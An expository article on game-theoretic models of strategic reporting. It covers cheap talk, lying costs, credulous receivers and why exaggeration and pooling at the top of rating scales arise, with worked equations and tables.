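# Lying costs, credulous receivers and inflated language in strategic reporting

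## Biased reports, cheap talk and the meaning of a lie

Strategic reporting is a subject in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. An informed party, the sender, reports to an uninformed party, the receiver, who must then act on the report. The sender wants the receiver to think somewhat better of things than the facts warrant, and the receiver knows this. Economists study how much information the reports still convey and how they are worded.

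A stock analyst at a brokerage firm knows more about a company than the firm's clients do and publishes a rating, which the clients use to decide whether to buy or sell. If the firm also earns fees from selling the company's new shares to the public, the analyst has a reason to make the stock look a little better than it is. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, also cite trading commissions and the wish to stay on good terms with managers who supply inside information as reasons. A teacher who writes a reference for a student is in a similar position. The teacher wants the student to get a better job than the student deserves, though probably not one the student will fail at.

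### The Crawford–Sobel game

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of such situations. In its most common version, the sender knows a number t between 0 and 1, called the sender's type. All values are equally likely beforehand, and a higher type is better news. The receiver sees the sender's message but not t, then chooses a number a as the action. The receiver's loss is (a − t)² and the sender's loss is (a − t − b)², where b is a positive number that both sides know.

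A receiver who knew t would therefore choose a = t, while the sender would like a = t + b, where b is the bias. If b is 0.1 and the company's true quality is 0.5, the analyst wants clients to act as if it were 0.6, and 0.9 would be too high. A receiver who is unsure of t does best by choosing the average of the types that could have sent the message.

The message affects the sender's and receiver's losses only through what the receiver concludes from it. Economists call this kind of reporting cheap talk.

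Theorists solve the game by looking for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each type of sender picks its best message given how the receiver responds, and the receiver picks her best action given her beliefs after each message. Those beliefs must follow from the senders' strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

Honest reporting is not an equilibrium here. If clients believed whatever number the analyst named, an analyst who saw 0.5 would name 0.6. If clients subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the analyst would add another 0.1, and so on without end. Talk can still convey information, because a message can be meaningful without being precise, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*. If the receiver distinguishes only a few broad possibilities, the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to tempt the sender.

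In an example from *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024), the sender's type can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the bias is 3/16. Honesty breaks down because a sender of type 0 who claims to be 1/4 gets an action only 1/16 away from the ideal, while the truth would leave a gap of 3/16. If the bias is below 1/8, claiming the next type up puts the action further from the sender's ideal than the truth would, so all four types can report honestly. This honest reporting depends on the coarse scale. When the type t can be any number between 0 and 1, a sender can always shade the truth by a small amount, so the messages have to be coarse instead.

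Suppose there are two messages, one for types below some boundary x and one for types above it. The receiver chooses x/2, the average of the lower group, after the low message and (1 + x)/2 after the high one. The sender at the boundary must be indifferent between the two actions, so its ideal action, x + b, must lie halfway between them. That gives x = 1/2 − 2b. With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. Types below 0.3 prefer the first action and types above 0.3 prefer the second.

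The boundary sits well below the middle, and this is where the bias shows. Senders lean towards the high message, so the high message has to cover more ground, and say less, before the boundary type stops preferring it. The same holds with more messages: each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium divides the types into intervals in this way, with the sender in effect reporting only which interval t lies in. (Their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired; the theorem stands.)

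The 4b rule limits how many intervals fit between 0 and 1. The table shows this for four values of the bias, using the most informative equilibrium in each case.

| Bias b | Intervals | Boundaries between them | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

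At b = 1/4, the boundary 1/2 − 2b reaches zero and the lower interval disappears. For b at or above 1/4, the receiver learns nothing and chooses 1/2 whatever the sender says. Even when b is small, there is a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender has no reason to make them informative. Farrell and Rabin regard babbling as absurd between people who share a language and have some interests in common, and researchers usually set it aside in applications.

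A type separates if no other type sends its message, so the message reveals the type. Types pool if they send the same message, and the receiver then learns only that the sender is one of them. In the Crawford–Sobel game with a continuous type and a positive bias, no interval of types, however short, separates.

### Why cheap talk cannot explain exaggeration

The model explains vagueness well. It explains much less about exaggeration, which is what people usually complain about in analysts' ratings and letters of reference.

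Nothing in the game ties a message to its dictionary meaning. In the example with b = 0.1, the two messages might be "between 0 and 0.3" and "between 0.3 and 1", in which case every sender tells the truth, if vaguely. They might be "0.9" and "1", in which case everyone except the very best type exaggerates. They might also be "1" for the lower group and "0" for the upper. As long as the receiver knows the code, her actions and both sides' losses are the same in all three cases. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, states the general result that swapping the messages of any cheap-talk equilibrium around, and the receiver's responses to match, gives another equilibrium. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job applicant says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low. So cheap talk is compatible with inflated language but gives no reason to expect it. Blume, Board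 and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, also use messages without built-in meaning, and remark that the notions of deception and language inflation then "have no content".

The bias also does not fool a rational receiver on average. A client who hears the high message acts on 0.65, the mean of all the types that send it. Some of these companies are worse than that and some are better, so the errors cancel. Particular clients can still do badly. At t = 0.31, the high message leads to an action 0.34 above the truth, while the low message would have led to one only 0.16 below it. But the client knew this could happen and allowed for it when choosing 0.65.

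This distrust hurts the sender too. Wolitzky shows that the sender's average loss equals the receiver's average loss plus b². With b = 0.1, that is about 0.041, against 0.01 if the receiver knew the truth. An analyst in this model would therefore be better off unable to lie. Kartik and colleagues point out an awkward implication for finance. If all clients were this rational and analysts' reports were cheap talk, banks would want to insulate their research departments from their deal-makers for their own benefit, without being forced to.

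Cheap talk can lead to exaggeration when the sender and receiver share a ranking of messages. In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) assume that both sides rank messages from low to high, that better types never send lower messages, and that receivers never respond to a higher message with a lower action. They then repeatedly discard any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. In the uniform version of the game, this leaves the equilibrium with the most intervals, which uses only the highest messages, so an upward bias leads to exaggeration. But the shared ranking already gives the messages some agreed meaning, and Gordon and colleagues present it that way. I think their result supports the view that exaggeration needs words to mean something before the game starts.

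### Lying costs and credulous receivers

Suppose that words have a fixed literal meaning. The simplest way to model this is to let the sender's message, or claim, be a number m on the same scale as the sender's type t, with the meaning "my type is m". The claim can be a sentence, or it can be a set of accounts or a test result that the sender has to submit. Because the claim has a literal meaning, it can be false by a measurable amount, and the model can include two features that a cheap talk model cannot.

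The first is a direct cost of misreporting. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes three sources of this cost. An authority may check some reports afterwards and punish false ones, as tax inspectors do with random audits. Falsifying a report can also take work. A manager who wants to overstate the firm's profits, for example, has to spend time and resources manipulating the books. And people may dislike lying, even when nobody will find out. Analysts whose pay and reputation depend on accurate forecasts face a similar cost.

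A convenient form for the lying cost is k(m − t)², which is added to the sender's loss from the receiver's action. The number k sets the weight of lying costs, and at k = 0 the model reduces to cheap talk. Because the difference is squared, a claim that is 0.2 too high is four times as costly as one that is 0.1 too high. Kartik considers it natural for each further step of a lie to cost more than the last. One justification he gives is a fixed chance of detection with fines that rise faster than the size of the misstatement. A separate line of research on "verifiable disclosure" covers the extreme case in which lying costs are so high that nobody lies, so senders can keep quiet but cannot make false claims.

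In Kartik's model, the cost of lying depends only on the claim and the truth, not on how the receiver interprets the claim. This suits costs that come from audits or the work of falsifying accounts. It fits conscience less obviously, since a person might mind misleading others more than saying something false. Eilat and Neeman (2022) attach the cost to deception instead.

The second feature is a credulous receiver, who takes the claim at face value and chooses a = m. A share α of receivers may be credulous, while the rest are strategic, meaning they know how senders behave in equilibrium and correct for it. Kartik and colleagues find this mixture plausible for markets, where a professional analyst addresses many investors who respond differently to the same recommendation. Credulity does not penalize a false claim, but it does make the sender care which number it reports, and in the algebra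 it works much like a lying cost.

### Lying, inflation and deception

Everyday speech treats lying and deceiving as nearly the same thing. Sobel separates them, and the models need the separation.

Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes what the sender believes to be true. If the sender knows the type is 0.8, the claim "0.9" is a lie, "between 0.7 and 1" is true, and "0.8" is the whole truth. Applying the definition requires knowing what the words mean and what the sender believes, but nothing about the audience. Many philosophers also require an intention to deceive. Sobel does not, and he cites an experiment in which Coleman and Kay asked people to judge whether the speaker lied in each of eight short stories. Their answers depended more on whether the speaker believed the statement was false than on whether it was actually false or whether the speaker meant to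 deceive.

Language is inflated when the sender claims more than it would if the receiver already knew the truth. With a lying cost of the form k(m − t)², a sender facing a fully informed receiver would say t, so any claim above t is inflated. If some receivers are credulous, the sender would tell them t + b, capped at 1, the top of the scale, even if every strategic receiver knew the truth. Only claims above that level are then inflated. Pure cheap talk has no inflation in this sense, because a sender whose audience already knew the type would not care which message it sent.

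Deception means causing a false belief, so whether a message is deceptive depends on how the receiver interprets it. Because a rational receiver is often left with some uncertainty through no fault of the sender, Sobel compares the message with the others the sender could have sent. He calls it deceptive if one of them would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth, in a sense he defines formally. Kartik and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires the sender to induce a false belief and exploit it. A half-disclosure that only leaves the receiver's belief imprecise is therefore not deceptive under their definition, but it is under Sobel's if full disclosure was possible.

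A true statement can mislead. Suppose an analyst correctly writes that a company's sales have risen in each of the last four quarters but leaves out that its largest customer has just cancelled. Many readers will conclude that sales will probably keep rising. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements "paltering". A fine for false statements would not apply, although the US Federal Trade Commission, whose guidelines Sobel discusses, accepts that omitting information can be deceptive.

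A lie can also deceive nobody. Suppose every teacher at a school rates students 0.2 too high, and every employer who reads the letters knows it. If a student who merits 0.6 gets a letter that says 0.8, the employer subtracts 0.2 and forms a correct belief from a false letter. But if a teacher decides to be honest and writes 0.6, the employer will still subtract 0.2 and underrate the student at 0.4.

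## Why a cost of lying produces exaggeration and not truth

The school example assumed that teachers overrate every student by 0.2. When lying has a cost, we can work out the amount of exaggeration from the sender's interests. With the quadratic cost k(m − t)², a higher k shrinks the exaggeration, but for any finite k, however large, almost every type still claims to be better than it is.

### The first small lie is almost free

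Suppose an analyst has a bias of b = 1/4 and a lying cost with k = 1, and clients believe whatever number the analyst names. Telling the truth leaves the clients' action 0.25 below the analyst's ideal, for a loss of 0.0625. Exaggerating by 0.01 moves the action 0.01 closer to the ideal and reduces this loss by 0.0049, while adding a lying cost of only 0.0001. The cost curve is flat at the truth, so a very small lie adds almost no lying cost, and the gain from moving the action closer to the ideal outweighs it. The analyst does best to exaggerate by b/(1 + k), which is 0.125 here.

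Clients who know this will subtract 0.125 from every claim. The analyst's best reply to a discount of d is to exaggerate by (b + d)/(1 + k), so the exaggeration rises to 0.1875. Clients adjust again, and it rises to 0.219, then 0.234. Under cheap talk, these adjustments never settle. With a lying cost, each increase is the previous one divided by 1 + k, so the exaggeration converges on b/k, or 0.25. Clients then subtract exactly what the analyst has added, and neither side has a reason to change. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) prove a similar convergence for a related model in *Truth and Deception*, whether receivers start by believing every report or by ignoring them all.

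However, the exaggeration cannot be a constant 0.25 for the very worst companies. If no company is worse than 0, clients cannot rate a company of type 0 below its true type, so its analyst gains nothing by claiming 0.25 and might as well say 0. The analyst covering a slightly better company then needs only a small exaggeration to distinguish it from a company of type 0. Exaggeration must therefore start at zero for the worst company and increase with company type, at a rate given by a differential equation.

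### Deriving the reporting rule

Let m(t) be the claim that type t makes, and suppose that better types make higher claims. A receiver who knows this rule can work back from any claim to the type that makes it, and she acts on that type. Choosing a claim therefore amounts to choosing which type to pass for. If a sender of type t passes for type s, the receiver chooses a = s, and the sender's loss is

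(s − t − b)² + k(m(s) − t)².

As s rises, the first term changes at the rate 2(s − t − b). The second changes at the rate 2k(m(s) − t)m′(s), where m′(s) is the slope of the rule, meaning how fast claims rise with the type. In equilibrium the sender must not want to pass for a slightly better or slightly worse type, so the two rates must cancel at s = t:

−2b + 2k(m(t) − t)m′(t) = 0, or m′(t) = b / [k(m(t) − t)].

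This is the sender's first-order condition. (Kartik's manuscript mistakenly puts a minus sign in front of the quadratic cost, which would reward lying, but the equations that follow are correct.) The slope m′ is positive because better types claim more, so m(t) − t must also be positive. Kartik proves more generally that wherever an interval of types separates and higher types never make lower claims, every type inside the interval exaggerates. Honest reporting would require m(t) = t, which would mean dividing by zero on the right-hand side.

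The first-order condition only rules out small deviations. To rule out large ones, we can substitute the equation for m′ into the derivative of the loss with respect to s, which gives 2(s − t)(1 + k·m′(s)). This is negative when s is below t and positive when s is above it, so the loss is smallest when the sender passes for its own type.

Exaggeration can signal a sender's type because the same inflated claim is a smaller lie for a higher type. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020), which adds outside evidence to a game of this kind, states the general requirement that higher types be more willing to inflate their reports in return for a better opinion of them from the receiver. It also compares the game to Michael Spence's model of education, in which able workers acquire degrees to show their ability, much as senders here exaggerate to show their type.

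The equation becomes easier to read in terms of the inflation, v = m − t. Since v′ = m′ − 1,

v′ = (b/k − v)/v.

When v is close to zero the right-hand side is huge, so inflation climbs very steeply just above the lowest type. It keeps rising as long as it is below b/k, but ever more slowly, and it never quite gets there. Separating the variables and integrating, with v = 0 at t = 0, gives t = −v − (b/k) ln(1 − kv/b). Because t + v = m, this is the same as

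e^(−km/b) = 1 − (k/b)(m − t).

A receiver can infer the type t from the claim m using a simple formula: t = m − (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)). She subtracts from the claim a discount that starts at zero and approaches b/k as claims get higher. No elementary formula gives the claim in terms of the type.

The bias b and the lying cost k affect an analyst's claims only through the ratio b/k. Doubling both would leave the published numbers unchanged, so a reader cannot tell from the claims alone whether the bias and the lying cost are both small or both large.

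### Why the lowest type does not exaggerate

The solution depends on the starting condition that type 0 claims 0, which economists call the Riley condition. Under this condition, the lowest type sends the message it would send if the receiver already knew its type, because it has no lower type to distinguish itself from.

The differential equation does not require the lowest type to be honest. Kartik and colleagues note that there are other separating equilibria in which even this type exaggerates, but these depend on strange beliefs. Type 0 could always claim 0 instead, and if the receiver still took it for type 0, it would avoid the lying cost and lose nothing. To deter this, she would have to respond to a claim of 0, the lowest possible, with an action above 2b, as if the claim came from a rather good type. That seems hard to defend in most applications, and theorists usually choose the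 equilibrium in which the lowest type is honest.

### A worked example

With b = 1/4 and k = 1 again, b/k is 1/4. A sender of type 0.018 claims 0.10, one of type 0.092 claims 0.25, and one of type 0.512 claims 0.75. The inflation is 0.082, 0.158 and 0.238 respectively, so most of its rise towards 0.25 happens among low types.

A sender of type 0.284 claims 0.50. The table shows how that sender would fare with this claim and four others. The entries are rounded, so the two parts do not always add up exactly to the total.

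| Claim | Type the receiver infers | Loss from the action | Lying cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.284 (the truth) | 0.114 | 0.176 | 0 | 0.176 |
| 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.013 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.284 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.109 |
| 0.60 | 0.373 | 0.026 | 0.100 | 0.126 |
| 0.70 | 0.465 | 0.005 | 0.173 | 0.178 |

If the sender tells the truth, the receiver takes it for type 0.114, because that is the type that normally claims 0.284. The sender avoids the lying cost, but the action ends up 0.42 below the sender's ideal instead of 0.25 below, so the sender's loss rises from 0.109 to 0.176. Claiming 0.70 would be about as bad, because the action would be nearly ideal but the lying cost would be too high.

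Exaggerating gets this sender no better an action than a receiver who knew the truth would take. The sender accepts a lying cost of 0.047 only to avoid being underrated. A sender of type 0.114 could make the same claim of 0.50, but its lying cost would be 0.149, about three times as much, so it does better by claiming 0.284. The receiver can therefore correctly infer the sender's type from an exaggerated claim.

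### Full separation when there is no highest type

As long as there is always a higher number to claim, the rule can go on forever. Kartik and colleagues prove this for a broad class of preferences and lying costs. If types have a lowest value but no highest one, then for any k above zero there is an equilibrium in which every type separates, and it is the only one with a smooth rule and an honest lowest type. In the quadratic case, types far up the scale exaggerate by almost exactly b/k. (If there is no lowest type either, a constant exaggeration of b/k solves the equation exactly.)

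The result holds for any positive k, however small, so the amount the receiver can learn jumps as soon as lying has a cost. At k = 0, with a constant bias, she learns only an interval, even if the scale has no top. At k = 0.01 she can learn the type exactly, from claims that are up to 25 too high when b = 1/4. An exaggeration of 25 costs the sender 6.25, a hundred times as much as an exaggeration of 0.25 costs when k = 1. Bertomeu and Cheynel also find full revelation as the lying cost shrinks towards zero, with exaggeration growing without limit. They remark that a sender facing this would probably refuse to report if it had the option.

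A very small k also makes the receiver's task harder, because she has to know b/k to decode a claim and the discount is then enormous. If she believes that k is 0.011 when it is 0.01, she subtracts about 22.7 instead of 25 and overrates the sender by 2.3. The same 10% mistake at k = 1 leads to an error of only 0.023. The theorem is correct for every positive k, but it is a much more believable description of real reporting when lying costs are moderate than when they are very small.

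The theorem also does not imply that full separation must happen, because less informative equilibria can exist alongside the separating one, at least in special cases. Kartik and colleagues focus on separating equilibria where they exist, as is common, and suggest that standard ways of ruling out implausible beliefs would favour these equilibria.

The assumption that the scale has no top is reasonable for some reports but not others. Kartik and colleagues think it suits a forecast of a share price or an estate agent's forecast of a house price, since these prices cannot fall below zero but have no natural ceiling. It does not suit a military expert's advice on how to split a fixed budget between the army and the air force. If there is a highest possible claim, as with most ratings and grades, some senders below the highest type would already make that claim under the rule, so higher types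 could not claim more.

### What happens without each assumption

The argument assumes that the marginal cost of lying is zero at the truth and rises with the size of the lie, that claims have a literal meaning both sides know, that the receiver knows the sender's bias, and that she discounts what she hears.

Honesty can become stable if the lying cost has a different shape, such as k|m − t|, where each increment of a lie adds the same cost, including the first. Against a receiver who believes every claim, a very small lie of size x then incurs a cost of kx and gains about 2bx. If k is at least 2b, no sender gains by lying, and honest reporting is an equilibrium. With b = 1/4, a k of 1/2 is enough. If k is below 2b and there is no highest type, separation requires the claim m = (2b/k)t, so exaggeration grows in proportion to the type, without limit. A cost that is flat at the truth therefore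 rules out honesty, but its growing steepness keeps exaggeration below b/k.

*Pre-auction strategic communication* (2026) uses the same flatness in a model of bidders who send messages before an auction. Bidders with values just above a threshold gain little from making the same false claim as those with higher values. When lying costs are small, they still make it, because the cost of the lie is even smaller than the gain.

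Unlike the quadratic cost, a fixed fine for any false claim, whatever its size, can make honesty an equilibrium. The fine must be at least b², the most a sender can gain by lying to a trusting receiver. If it is smaller, some senders lie, and they cannot distinguish themselves by the size of their lies because they all pay the same fine, so communication among them is cheap talk. Real penalties often have a maximum, so they fall between a fixed fine and the quadratic cost. Once a lie is large enough to reach the maximum, making it larger does not increase the penalty. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) cites a result by Caskey that such limits can lead low types to pool, whereas under the quadratic cost those types reveal themselves.

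Without literal meanings the game is cheap talk again. Bertomeu analyses a less drastic case, in which the sender has a standard for honest reporting that the receiver cannot see. For example, an analyst may have to justify a price target with a private valuation model, and incur the lying cost for departing from the model's output instead of from the truth. The receiver can no longer decode claims exactly, because two analysts who cover equally good companies may have models that give different numbers. If the model's output equals the type plus an error, and types and errors are normally distributed, average inflation above the model's output is b/k times the amount the receiver's action moves per unit of claim. With no model error, her action moves one for one with the claim, and average inflation is b/k as before. If the errors vary as much as the types do and k = 1, Bertomeu's formulas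 imply that her action moves by only 0.62 per unit of claim, and average inflation falls to 0.62 b/k.

A tougher penalty can also make the report less informative in that model. In the example just given, the report removes about 72% of the receiver's uncertainty, measured as variance. If k rises to 4, the figure drops to 56%. The analyst knows the company's true quality and wants the receiver's action to fit it, so when the lying cost is low, the analyst partly corrects the model's mistakes. A high cost ties the report to the model's output, including its mistakes. Enforcement brings reports closer to the prescribed number, which makes them more informative only if that number is a good measure of the company's quality.

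The receiver's knowledge of the bias matters because she cannot infer both the sender's type and the bias from one claim. With k = 1, a claim of 0.50 corresponds to type 0.284 if the bias is 0.25, 0.401 if it is 0.10, and 0.50 if there is none. A receiver who does not know the analyst's bias can only average over the possibilities. Kartik and colleagues compare their result with a cheap-talk model by Morgan and Stocken, in which the sender's bias is either zero or some positive amount and only the sender knows which. Full separation is impossible in that model even if the scale has no top. Lying costs can help with this uncertainty, because inflation of b/k varies less between senders when k is large. Bertomeu and Cheynel find, in an extension of their model where the receiver does not know the sender's motives, that a higher lying cost can make reports more informative.

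The receiver has to know the sender's lying cost as well. Suppose clients assume k = 1 and subtract 0.25 from each report, but one unusually scrupulous analyst has k = 4. That analyst's best reply is to exaggerate by 0.10, so clients rate the company 0.15 below its true quality. Other analysts' exaggeration gives the scrupulous analyst some reason to exaggerate too, but the analyst's companies are still underrated.

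A sender exaggerates even when receivers believe everything. The exaggeration is then b/(1 + k), or 0.125 in the example, and receivers overrate the sender by the same amount. If receivers subtract 0.125 from the claim, the sender exaggerates by 0.1875 and they overrate it by half as much as before. Discounting also increases the sender's loss from telling the truth. An honest sender of type 0.284 loses 0.0625 with a receiver who takes the claim at face value, and 0.176 with one who expects exaggeration.

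## Why the highest types make the same claim

Many reports use a scale with a maximum. A hotel, for example, cannot get six stars out of five. When types and claims both run from 0 to 1, the separating rule fails near the top. With b = 1/4 and k = 1, a sender of type 0.755 already claims 1, so senders of higher types cannot claim more.

Kartik proves that if claims have a ceiling and better types never make lower claims, no equilibrium separates all the types. This holds for any positive bias and any finite lying cost.

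### The claims run out before the types do

Suppose that every type separated. Claims would then have to follow the differential equation for separating types, m′(t) = b/[k(m(t) − t)]. They could not jump, because a sender just above a jump would switch to the claim just below it, which would greatly reduce the lying cost and barely change the action. This leaves only type 0's claim undetermined.

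If type 0 is honest, inflation grows with the type. But a sender of type t can exaggerate by at most 1 − t, so a sender of type 0.99 can exaggerate by at most 0.01. At some type below 1, the inflation that the rule requires therefore reaches this limit, and the claim reaches 1 even though there are still higher types.

If type 0 starts with a higher claim, the claims stay higher, because two solutions of the equation cannot cross. Claims then reach 1 at an even lower type, so the types cannot all be separated.

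The problem also appears among senders near the top. We keep b = 1/4 and k = 1, and suppose that type 1 claims 1 and the receiver responds with an action of 1. A sender of type 0.9 who reveals its type loses at least 0.0625, because the action falls 0.25 short of its ideal. If it copies type 1, it loses only 0.0325, made up of 0.0225 from the action and 0.01 in lying costs. Every type within 2b/(1 + k) of the top gains by copying type 1, so a higher k narrows this range but never eliminates it. At k = 100, the range still includes every type above about 0.995.

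Kartik notes that if telling the truth has the lowest lying cost for every type, as it does with the cost k(m − t)², no equilibrium separates all the types, even one in which better types sometimes make lower claims. This result does depend on the conflict of interest, since at b = 0 every type can tell the truth.

### Where pooling begins

The furthest type that could separate is the one whose claim under the rule is exactly 1. Setting m = 1 in the receiver's decoding formula gives this type as

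1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b)).

With b = 1/4 and k = 1 this is 0.755, but in equilibrium separation ends at a lower type. If everyone below 0.755 followed the rule and everyone above it claimed 1, the receiver would answer a claim of 1 with the average of the types that make it, which is 0.877. A sender of type 0.70, who claims 0.944 under the rule, has a total loss of 0.122. If it claimed 1 instead, its lying cost would be somewhat higher, but the action would rise from 0.70 to 0.877, close to its ideal of 0.95. Its total loss would fall to 0.095, so it would join the types claiming 1.

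Each lower type that joins brings down the average of the pool, which makes the top claim less attractive. The lie also gets bigger for each further type. Pooling stops spreading at a type that is indifferent between claiming 1 and revealing itself. This is the cutoff, c. If everyone above it sends the same message, the receiver's action after that message is (1 + c)/2, and the cutoff type's indifference condition is

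((1 − c)/2 − b)² + k(1 − c)² = b² + k(m(c) − c)².

The left-hand side is the cutoff type's loss if it claims 1, and the right-hand side is its loss if it makes its own claim under the rule, m(c). With b = 1/4 the condition simplifies to

c(1 − c)/4 = k[(1 − c)² − (m(c) − c)²].

The left-hand side is now what the cutoff type gains from the better action, and the right-hand side is the extra lying cost. No formula gives c directly, but it is easy to find numerically. The table shows the results for three values of k. At this bias, cheap talk conveys no information.

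| Lying cost k | Furthest type that could separate | Cutoff c | Claim just below the cutoff | Receiver's action after a claim of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

At k = 1, senders up to type 0.66 reveal themselves with claims that rise from 0 to 0.90. All higher types claim 1, and nobody makes a claim between 0.90 and 1. For the cutoff type, moving up to the top claim raises the receiver's action from 0.66 to 0.83 and cuts the sender's loss from the action from 0.063 to 0.006. Its lying cost rises by the same amount, from 0.059 to 0.115.

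A sender of type 1 tells the truth in this equilibrium, but the receiver underrates it by 0.17 because she cannot distinguish it from the other senders who make the same claim. She overrates a sender just above the cutoff by about as much, and her estimate is right on average for the pool.

Kartik proves that an equilibrium of this form exists for every positive k. For b at or above 1/4 it is essentially the only one of this form, so the cutoffs in the table do not depend on a choice among equilibria. He also proves that in equilibria with a single pool, a higher k raises the cutoff whenever the cutoff is above zero. The receiver then learns strictly more, because the types that already revealed themselves still do, and additional types now reveal themselves too.

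The ceiling also changes what an outsider could learn from the claims, because the cutoff depends on more than b/k. The claims of separating types still depend only on that ratio. With b = 1/2 and k = 2, the cutoff is 0.63 instead of 0.66, a difference so small that measuring b and k separately from it would require very good data.

### Different ways to claim the top

So far everyone above the cutoff has sent a single message. But a teacher can call a student "outstanding" or "the best I have taught in years", and both may amount to the same claim of 1. Phrases with the same literal meaning have the same lying cost, so the choice between them is cheap talk. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, treats this as communication through two channels at once, a costly claim and free talk. For example, a company might file earnings figures that are costly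 to falsify and add explanations that have no lying cost.

Types above the cutoff can therefore split into several pools, each making the top claim in different words. The split follows the Crawford–Sobel logic, so each pool must be 4b wider than the one below it. Two pools fit only if the interval above the cutoff is wider than 4b, which is impossible when b is 1/4 or more.

When b = 0.1 and k = 0.02, types below 0.052 separate, with claims from 0 to 0.74. All higher types claim 1, but those between 0.052 and 0.326 use one phrase and those above 0.326 use another. The receiver takes action 0.19 after the first phrase and 0.66 after the second. Because nearly every type claims to be the highest, she learns almost entirely from the choice of phrase. She still learns roughly what she would from cheap talk, where the boundary is 0.30 and the actions are 0.15 and 0.65.

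As k rises, more types separate and the group at the top shrinks until there is room for only one pool. With b = 0.1, single-pool equilibria exist once k reaches about 0.22. Kartik proves that this threshold is below 1/4 for every bias, and that there are always several pools when k is below the threshold.

The argument requires several phrases with the same lying cost. An employer who must pick a number on a form with no space for comments has only one way to make the highest claim. This restriction makes no difference when the bias b is at least 1/4. For smaller biases and low lying costs, Kartik's proof that an equilibrium of this form exists relies on having several ways to say the same thing.

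### When reports reveal nothing

At the extreme, the cutoff is zero and all types send the same message, a claim of 1. The receiver learns nothing and chooses 1/2. Type 0 has the strongest reason to break away, since it tells the biggest lie, at a cost of k. If it claims 1 its loss is (1/2 − b)² + k, and if it reveals itself its loss is b². It stays in the pool if the first loss is no greater than the second, which simplifies to

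b ≥ k + 1/4.

Under cheap talk, reports of this kind reveal nothing once the bias reaches 1/4. A lying cost of k raises that threshold by k, so at k = 1 the bias would have to reach 1.25, which is more than the length of the whole scale.

At b = 1/4 no positive k satisfies the condition, so even a tiny lying cost makes reports somewhat informative where cheap talk would convey nothing. But a tiny cost adds little information. At k = 0.01 the cutoff is 0.013, so the lowest 1.3% of types reveal themselves, with claims of up to about 0.82, and the other 98.7% all claim 1.

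### Very high and very low lying costs

As k grows, reports approach the truth. The receiver's action is always between 0 and 1, so no lie can gain a sender more than (1 + b)². No sender will tell a lie whose cost exceeds that amount, so no lie can be larger than (1 + b)/√k. Kartik points out that this kind of argument applies to every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, including those he otherwise sets aside.

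That bound is loose. At b = 1/4 and k = 100, it allows lies of up to 0.125, while the types that separate exaggerate by less than b/k = 0.0025. The pool shrinks at a similar rate. For large k, the indifference condition implies that it covers roughly the top 1.6b/k of the scale, or 0.004 in this case. So the theorem that full separation is impossible matters a great deal when lying costs are low or moderate, but has little practical importance when they are very high.

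When k is close to zero, the rule reaches the top of the scale almost at once, and nearly everyone pools there. On a scale without a top, Kartik and colleagues instead find full separation at any positive k. Both results are right, and which one matters in practice depends on the length of the scale relative to b/k. If the scale runs from 0 to T, the highest type that could separate is T − (b/k)(1 − e^(−kT/b)). With b = 1/4 and k = 0.01, b/k is 25, so only the lowest 2% of types could separate on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the lowest 97.5% on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A five-star rating and a share price forecast can therefore work very differently even if the people making them have the same bias and dislike of lying.

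A very small lying cost also settles which words people use, which cheap talk leaves open. With b = 0.1 and k at or below 0.0075, there is an equilibrium in which types below 0.30 and types above it form the same two groups as under cheap talk, and the receiver takes the same actions. Every type claims to be type 1, so the language is as inflated as it can be. Kartik proves that such an equilibrium exists for small enough k at almost every bias. One exception is b = 1/4, which is why a few types separate there however small k is.

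### No incentive to separate

The cheap-talk game usually has several equilibria, including babbling. Adding a small lying cost and letting it shrink towards zero leaves only some of them. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, describe the remaining equilibria with a condition they call "no incentive to separate". Under this condition, the lowest type must be at least as well off in equilibrium as it would be if the receiver knew its type.

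The worst type can want the receiver to know the truth, because the sender in this game wants to look only slightly better than it is. Suppose b = 0.1 and an analyst covers a company of type 0, so the analyst would like clients to act as if the type were 0.1. If clients ignore all reports, they choose 0.5 and the analyst loses (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. If they knew the truth, they would choose 0 and the analyst would lose only 0.01. The analyst would therefore prefer to prove that the company is the worst type, so babbling fails the condition. In the equilibrium with two intervals, clients choose 0.15 after the low message and the analyst loses 0.0025. This is less than the 0.01 the analyst would lose if clients knew the truth, so this equilibrium passes.

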